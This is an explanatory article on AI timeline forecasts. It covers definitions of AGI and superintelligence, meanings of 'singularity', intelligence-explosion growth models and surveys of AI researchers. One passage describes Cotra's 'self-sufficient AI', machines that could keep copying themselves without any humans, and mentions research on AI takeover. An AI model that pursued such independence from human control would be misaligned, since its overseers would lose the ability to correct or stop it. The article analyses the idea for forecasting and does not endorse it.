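# Expert forecasts of general AI, superintelligence and the singularity, and their use in law

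## What is being forecast, from today's AI to machines that do not need people

Forecasts of advanced AI estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Forecasters also estimate dates for earlier events, such as when an AI company will no longer need human programmers, and for later ones, such as superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. People in the field call these forecasts "timelines". Mathematicians were already making them in the 1960s, and research groups now revise theirs several times a year. The forecast dates range from 2027 to well into the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but much of it arises because people use the same name for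 different events.

### The stages in order

The sequence starts with today's AI agents. An agent takes a goal in plain language and works towards it on a computer, writing programs, running them, reading the results and trying again, with little help. The next stages are the automation of coding, the automation of AI research as a whole, AGI, superintelligence, and finally machines that could carry on without people.

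The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has written unusually exact tests for the middle of this sequence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call an AI an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test doesn't require a list of everything a programmer does. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a stricter version for calculations, in which the AI, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, must get through the coding as fast as the human coders would without AI.

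Besides coding, AI research requires choosing a direction, picking experiments and working out what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so a company with limitless free programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to run and would waste many of them on bad ideas. The next stage is therefore the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has one roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forecasters watch this stage closely because AI would by then be doing the work that improves AI, which could set off a rapid series of improvements known as an "intelligence explosion".

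AGI usually comes next, although the AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term because people use it for so many things. Its nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Nobody yet knows how to measure these gaps, and the AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough.

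A superintelligence could still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, proposed self-sufficient AI as a further stage in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems with enough machines and power of its own to keep copying itself if every human died.

The stages may not arrive in this order or at an even pace. An AI might run a laboratory's research while remaining weak at something research rarely needs, such as close visual work, and that weakness could delay AGI for some time. One new system might also pass several tests at once. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from automated research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power is available.

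### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now somewhere between capable agents and automated research. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a set success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and that in May METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As of December, the strongest public models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also speed up the development of their successors. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, placed the field at "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted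 in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* About a year later METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months before that estimate, even the most aggressive model by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that a speed-up as large as the one they now infer would arrive by November. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

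### Four meanings of "singularity"

Writers on the future borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and physics to describe technological progress so fast that it looks vertical on a graph. The physicist Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, speaking in the 1950s of "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea further back, to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction as his model for all technology. Adams later applied the same law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini also cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity, but four meanings of the term matter for reading forecasts.

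The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argues that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Growth stays finite but becomes so steep that it looks like a rupture to anyone without enhancements. Kurzweil expects people to gain those enhancements by merging with their technology, in a world that is "still human". He thinks the curve can be used to predict dates because it is smooth, and he puts the singularity in the mid-2040s.

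In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as the point where prediction fails, "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

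In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a machine better than itself. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from this paper.

The fourth and strongest meaning is independence, where machines drive progress and no longer need people to keep them running. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would fit this meaning.

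Writers often conflate these, partly because each makes the others easier to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the strong versions of the first three contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Nobody can make that prediction if Vinge is right, because it requires outguessing a mind smarter than their own, and it far underestimates progress if Good is right, because the new minds would be designing the chips.

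These developments could also occur separately. Technology could keep accelerating with people in control and no superhuman mind anywhere. Vinge considered this case and expected from it only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Enhanced humans could make prediction fail without any AI acting alone. Runaway self-improvement does not require AI to be independent of people either. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates three loops in which AI might improve AI, through better software, better chip technology and more chip production. The research group expects the software loop to close first and the chip production loop last. An explosion in software alone could therefore happen while people still maintain the buildings it runs in and operate the factories that make its chips.

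Machines could also become independent of people without rapidly improving themselves. Cotra expects self-sufficient machines to improve themselves quickly, but she deliberately leaves this out of her definition, so machines that mined, built and repaired at the speed of ordinary industry would qualify. "The singularity will come by 2045" could therefore mean steep growth with people still in charge, or machines that no longer need people, and one of these could happen decades before the other.

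### Three definitions of general AI

The term "AGI" has the same problem, but less severely. Much of the forecasting literature relies on three tests. Large surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses its own test, and OpenAI has used a third since its founding charter.

| Test | How good the AI must be | Work it must cover | Limit on cost |
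|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers, without help | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than human workers |
| LEAP | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| OpenAI | Better than "humans", and "highly autonomous" | "Most economically valuable work" | None |

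A system could do all desk work better than nine out of ten professionals, cost three times as much as they do, and have no body. It would pass LEAP's test if a company had put it on sale. It would not count as HLMI, both because it could not repair a roof and because it would cost more than the people it replaced. It would meet OpenAI's definition only if desk work makes up most economically valuable work, and the definition does not specify whether to measure that by wages, hours, or number of tasks. If the system cost ten times as much as the professionals, it would fail LEAP's test, but its status under OpenAI's definition would not change.

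People have already disagreed about whether the same model meets the same definition of AGI. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence because the model still could not do some useful mental work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

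Definitions vary even under the same label. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defines HLMI more loosely, requiring only that machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so machines could qualify without being able to repair a roof. LEAP's main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile, but a footnote to the same article refers to "top human performance". The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. Researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

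Some researchers leave economics out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes a test by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. The test compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory was a conspicuous gap. Such scores show where a system falls short, but they don't measure whether anyone would hire it to do a job.

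Forecasts that use the same test can still refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its widespread use and from its measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to adopt electricity. AI could spread much faster because companies can deliver it over the internet; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Cotra's last stage also depends on the difference between capability and use. Machines able to run the power stations, and so to survive without people, might still fail to survive alone if people had gone on running the stations.

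### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives the probability that an event will have happened by each of several years, such as 2030 and 2040, rather than naming a single year. The median is the year by which this probability reaches 50%, so the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. The 25% year is the year by which it reaches 25%. For a group, "the median forecast" usually means the middle answer when all the members' answers are put in order.

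These spreads are often lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty. Someone who heard only "2032" would not know that he thought it might be eighteen months away or might take most of a lifetime. He has since moved his forecast much earlier, which is another reason to note when a forecast was made.

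A forecast's conditions are easier to miss. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. That agreement is the question's resolution, the rule for judging later whether the forecast came true. Assuming it happens, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. Including it moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s, seven or eight years later. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

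Other conditions concern the world. The HLMI surveys ask researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes a great war or an economic collapse. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast for 2027 conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same article they urge the industry to slow down. If it did, a 2027 without the predicted advances would not prove them wrong. To turn such a forecast into an unconditional one, the reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to fail and how likely the event would then be. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down on purpose. A reader who accepts that figure, but thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the event's chance to 10%, should put the overall chance at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, which is 45%. The reader then considers the event slightly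 unlikely, but may not disagree with the forecaster about the technology.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some surveys ask for the probability that AGI will arrive by a given year, while others ask for the year by which its arrival reaches a given probability. People answer the two differently, even though both should produce the same curve. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of framing at ten to fifteen years.

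Two people can agree on the median and still disagree about nearly everything that matters to someone deciding now. For example, two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, give these chances of AGI at the end of 2026, using the same test and no conditions.

| AGI by the end of | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5% | 30% |
| 2036 | 25% | 42% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 85% | 58% |
| 2060 | 95% | 65% |
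| 2100 | 99% | 80% |

Anna and Ben would both answer "2040" if asked when AGI will arrive. Anna thinks AI is advancing fairly steadily and that we know how far it has to go. Ben thinks current methods may get there very soon, but that if they don't, finding the missing idea could take generations. Ben therefore sees six times the risk that Anna does of AGI upsetting a five-year contract. He also sees a serious chance, which Anna does not, that AGI will never arrive during the life of a building meant to last until 2100.

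If five years pass without AGI, Anna and Ben each remove the probability they had put on those years and rescale the rest to 100%. Anna had put only 5% there, so her median barely moves, to about 2041. Ben had put 30% there, which leaves 70 of his 100 points. Half of 70 is 35, so his new median is the year when his original running total reaches 30 + 35 = 65, which is 2060. His median has moved back twenty years, although he has learned only that AGI did not arrive in the first five.

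## Theory of growth and the argument for an intelligence explosion

The oldest reason to expect a sudden speed-up in AI comes from reasoning about feedback, not from data on AI. If a system can improve itself, each advance can bring the next one sooner. Good applied this idea to machines that design machines. Other researchers have applied it to populations and economies, and much the same equation describes all three. The equation shows what runaway progress would require, but attempts to calculate dates from it have been much less successful.

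### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's 1965 argument takes only a few lines. Once a machine could design machines better than itself, he wrote, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That word covers several steps that people can and do question. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates them into three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
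2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers makes each premise conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A war or a decision not to continue could stop them.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers could in principle copy what it does, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. A learning program can usually be improved, so a better one should follow. But if the first human-level AI is a copy of a human brain, making the copy more exact would not make it cleverer.

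The third premise contains Good's step. Suppose an AI is more intelligent than its designers by some margin. If the extra intelligence makes it a sufficiently better designer, it can build a successor more intelligent than itself by the same margin, and the successor can do the same. This assumes that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

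He also shows how it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is cleverer than the one that designed it, just as Good said, yet the gains add up to only about 21% however long the series runs. Good's argument therefore works only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

"Too quickly" means little without a scale for intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, can make the argument fail. He suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. Whether other abilities would rise with it is then a separate question, and he finds such a rise more plausible for science than for happiness.

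### The same argument in equations

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research the AI can do in a year on a fixed set of chips. Let I be the cumulative research input, meaning all the research work anyone has done on the software so far. Suppose that

S = I^r

The exponent r is the return on research. Each time the total research input doubles, the software doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the input makes the software four times as good.

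While people do the research, I grows at whatever pace companies hire. Once the software does all of it, the rate at which I grows is S itself:

dI/dt = S = I^r

Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate of research input, I^(r−1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates. If r is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls.

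Each doubling of S requires research input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) and takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. That ratio is about 0.89 for r = 1.2 and about 1.19 for r = 0.8.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With r = 1.2, each later doubling takes about 0.891 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 10.7 months and the third 9.5 months. These shrinking intervals add up to 12 / (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months, so the equation implies that software doubles infinitely many times, and becomes infinitely good, in just over nine years.

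| Return on research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to improve about a thousandfold | Time to improve about a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 25 years | 164 years |

Progress continues when r is below 1. With r = 0.8, the software improves without limit, roughly as the fourth power of time, but in the equation its level is finite at any given time.

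The first few years look similar in all three cases. With r = 1.2, the second doubling is only about six weeks shorter than the first, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. Handing research over to AI could also cause a large one-off jump in speed whatever the value of r, because there would be many more researchers. A measured speed-up inside an AI company is therefore not enough to show that r is above 1.

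### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation of this type to real data in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* five years before Good's paper. They reasoned that in most species crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food. People, however, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might produce better technology, which would support faster growth.

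They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each time half of the remaining years pass, the population doubles. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7%, over a period that included several technological revolutions.

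At t = 2026.87 the formula divides by zero and the population becomes infinite. That value falls in mid-November, but Friday the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The formula did well for three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was ahead of the formula even in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. After that the population quickly fell behind. For the start of 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people, while the real number is a little over 8 billion.

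World population could not have followed the curve indefinitely. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) calculates that the doubling time would have had to shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Population left the curve because more resources stopped leading to more children. Throughout the period the curve was based on, people who could feed more children had generally raised more, but in the twentieth century, families in one country after another became richer and chose to have fewer. World population growth peaked in 1968, eight years after the curve was published, and has since fallen by half.

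Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for this choice. The formula has no term for it, but the paper calls for that outcome in its last pages, with the birth rate cut to about half and families of just over two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls it as a tongue-in-cheek warning. On this reading, the point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and that people should curb population growth before physical limits did.

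Whatever the paper's intent, the episode is a good test of fitted singularities. A close fit to nearly two thousand years of data, followed by thirty years of accurate prediction, did not make the date reliable. The margin of five and a half years measured only how well the data fixed the date if the curve was right. An infinite result shows that some assumption must fail before the date, but the fit does not show which one or when.

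Refitting the curve only delays the date at which it reaches infinity by a few years. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* finds that population followed this kind of curve only from about 1700, after many centuries of slower growth that followed a different curve. The curve for the later period reaches infinity in 2030.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population growth slowed, but economic output kept rising quickly, and output may be the better measure of a society's capacity to invent. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) therefore fits a similar equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when about four million people lived at subsistence level, to 2019. The bigger the economy became, the faster it tended to grow. The earliest doublings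 of output probably took millennia, while the most recent took only the years from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman added chance to the equation. A plague or an early invention can shift everything that comes after it, so the model generates many possible histories instead of one curve. In some, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but avoidable. When the model starts from output in 2019, however, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69, and the median year of explosion is 2047.

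Such a tiny number can only describe what happens inside the model. Roodman's plainer account of the same work, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a 95% range of sixteen years either side of 2047. He notes that this range leaves out any doubt about whether the equation has the right form. He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each point and predicting that point. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model predicted. All four data points since 1990 fell below its predictions, which is an early sign of the kind of departure that ended the fit of von Foerster's curve.

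Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate greatly or collapse. He doesn't think output will become infinite. His best argument for this instability comes from economic theory. In the standard model of growth, output depends on workers, capital and technology. If all three grow through reinvested output, steady growth almost never occurs. Economists get steady growth by assuming that something, usually population, grows at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on output.

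In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, who has since worked on AI at Forethought, offers an explanation for why growth in the richest countries has been so even. New ideas take more and more effort to find, so steady progress needs ever more people looking for them. For most of history, more output meant more people, and growth accelerated. Once rising incomes no longer led families to have more children, growth stopped accelerating. The same theory implies that growth would accelerate again if output could again be turned into more researchers.

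AI could do this, since a company can use its revenue to buy chips and run more copies of a model. Roodman's work is therefore somewhat relevant to AI, although his data do not cover it. Growth need not become infinite to matter. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites a threshold of 20–30% annual growth in world output, roughly ten times the present rate.

### How large is r?

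To estimate r for software, researchers compare how fast programs have become more efficient with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, did this for several kinds of software in 2024. It estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which is below the threshold, and at about 1.4 for computer vision, which has some of the better data. All the estimates had wide uncertainty.

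Neither figure applies directly to AI that does its own research. The data come from years when laboratories were buying more chips as well as hiring more people, so some of the progress came from the extra chips. Correcting for that lowers r. Efficiency figures also miss some improvements, such as abilities that developers add after training, and counting those raises r. Davidson and Tom Houlden made both corrections in a 2025 paper for Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, and gave a middle value of 1.2 within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range extends well below and above the threshold of 1, so the evidence leans towards acceleration but does not establish it.

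Their paper models a speed-up driven by software alone, starting when AI can do all AI research and holding the stock of chips fixed. Besides r, the model has two inputs. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over, for which they use a range of 2 to 32 times. The second is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. As software approaches those limits, r falls towards zero and the explosion dies out. They run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and record how fast progress becomes in each run.

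Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from better chips and better software combined. This is a large acceleration but far from an infinite one. Part of the acceleration comes from the initial jump, which can fit several years of progress into one even if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden are open about how much guesswork went into the ranges. The 60% is best read as a careful statement of what they believe, conditional on AI having taken over the research. It is not a forecast of when that will happen. The AI Futures Model simulates the same feedback in more detail.

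### What could hold an explosion back

A shortage of computing power for experiments, which would slow even a company with unlimited free programmers, could also prevent an explosion, but the equation above ignores it. Suppose that doubling AI labour, with chips fixed, raises useful research by only a fraction *a* of a doubling. The condition for an explosion then becomes *a* × r > 1. If r is 1.2 before allowing for scarce chips, *a* must be above 0.83, so even a modest shortage would prevent the explosion.

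Davidson replies that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can choose them well, stop failures early and test ideas on small models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This reply works only if small experiments are informative about large models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour can replace computing power in 2025, using data from four AI companies, and their result depended on that assumption. They found that labour could readily replace computing power measured in the ordinary way, but not when it was measured by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This objection seems the most serious, and the data do not yet settle it.

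A second objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This does not rule out an explosion, because r already takes it into account. Steady progress requires a growing research effort for any value of r, and an explosion depends on whether progress supplies the extra effort. Over the four decades studied, research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year and chip density by about 35%, which implies an r of roughly 5. The same study's figures for the American economy as a whole imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only the r for chips is above the threshold. Roodman makes the related point that growth in a whole economy can accelerate even while the returns to research fall, provided that capital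 and labour grow too.

Physical limits rule out the infinite result. Chalmers accepts this but argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the limits, so an explosion could go very far before it ended. Kurzweil's answer is what Fisher and Severini describe as a cascade of S-shaped curves, in which each technology levels off and a new one takes over. This has often happened, but a successor is not guaranteed to arrive on time. Davidson and Houlden's lower figure for the room available is six factors of ten, which corresponds to the millionfold improvement in the table above. Progress would slow down well before the end, however, because r would be falling.

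Finally, the slowest task can limit the speed of research. If AI made nine tenths of research work instantaneous and left the last tenth unchanged, research would go only ten times faster. Some steps are hard to speed up, such as a training run that takes three months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs, since software that needs half the computation can finish in half the time. That would leave less of the gain for improving the model, so the explosion would be slower but could still happen. The objection is strongest where an essential step still depends on people or physical processes. It therefore applies more to forecasts about the whole economy, which includes factories and building sites, than to forecasts about software.

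### Why the equations do not give a date

Even if every assumption is granted, the equation is of very little use for predicting timing. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation reaches infinity after about 31 years with r = 1.05, nine years with r = 1.2 and three and a half years with r = 2. All three values lie within Davidson and Houlden's range. With r = 0.95, which the data are too imprecise to distinguish from 1.05, the equation never reaches infinity.

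Those periods also begin only when AI takes over the research, and the equations don't predict when that will happen. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. That forecast could not have come from his argument, which starts with the machine already built. Forecasting when the first one will be built requires evidence about AI itself, or the judgement of people who work on it.

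## Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest way to gather expert judgement is to ask many researchers the same question and combine their answers. Such surveys have produced the most widely quoted dates for general AI. The dates depend on small details of wording and arithmetic, and the same survey can produce dates seventy years apart.

### The dates since 2012

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence within thirty years after HLMI.

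AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the main series since then, with a stricter definition of HLMI. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. In October 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Baobao Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019. Their result appears in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of when people expect computers to have minds.

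| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | About 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | All or almost all tasks people can do now | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
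| AI Impacts, 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, as one would expect if AI had progressed about as fast as researchers predicted. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because those from the original two conferences held much the same views as the others.

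Forecasts for particular abilities changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and eleven moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so the shift was roughly a tenth of the expected time, compared with a third for HLMI. Perhaps researchers had come to expect faster progress after the first few years. It seems at least as likely that a year of startling news changed their general impression of the field more than their estimates of what AI could do next.

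AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, so even the newest answers in its survey series predate the AI of 2025 and 2026. It published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

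### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two versions of its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half get the fixed-probabilities version, which asks how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get the fixed-years version, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three answers. It uses the gamma distribution, a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, with one number controlling its shape and another stretching it over a longer or shorter time. It then averages the heights of all the curves in each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

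A consistent person would produce the same curve in either version. For example, someone might think that HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, and a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. They would answer 3, 20 and 66 years in the fixed-probabilities version, and 29%, 50% and 75% in the fixed-years version.

In practice, the two forms of the question produce different answers. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while the fixed-years group gave the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This produces the well-known date of 2047, which neither group gave.

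The difference may arise because asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that such a year exists. Respondents who doubted this had to volunteer the answer "never", whereas those in the fixed-years group could express the same doubt by entering a low probability. The gamma curves have a similar bias because they all eventually approach 100%. AI Impacts entered "never" answers as 100 million years.

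In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski tested how much analysis choices affect the results. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three answers. He tried more flexible curves that can, and the combined forecast barely changed.

The method of combining people's answers matters far more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 80%, 55%, 5% and 0%. The mean is 47%, which puts even odds after 2040, but the median is 55%, which puts them before 2040. With two confident people and three doubters, the mean can reach 50% first. Adamczewski found that switching from means to medians had a large effect on the survey's results, but he had very little confidence that it was an improvement. The mean reflects how strongly the minority disagrees, but a few wild answers can distort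 it more than they would the median. Which is better depends on whether the people with extreme views know something the others don't, and that can't be determined from the survey.

The change he was most confident about was showing how widely the answers range, which leaves the forecast itself unchanged. A single date hides that range, and a large sample can make the problem worse. The 2023 survey had more respondents than the 2022 survey, so it estimated the average opinion more precisely, but its respondents agreed with one another no more closely. Researchers also seem to underestimate the disagreement. When AI Impacts asked how far their own view of HLMI's timing differed from that of a typical AI researcher, only 10% answered "a lot".

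### The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations

Some respondents in 2023 instead answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation rather than every task. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier.

The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question gave a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking more sceptical people about FAOL. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not a fluke.

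Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering the FAOL question might have allowed for wars and disasters. A rough calculation shows that this cannot be the main reason. A straight line between the two FAOL figures gives about a 15% chance by 2047, against 50% for HLMI. To close that gap, respondents would have to think there was at least a 70% chance of a disruption before 2047 severe enough to prevent full automation by then, and it is hard to believe that many did.

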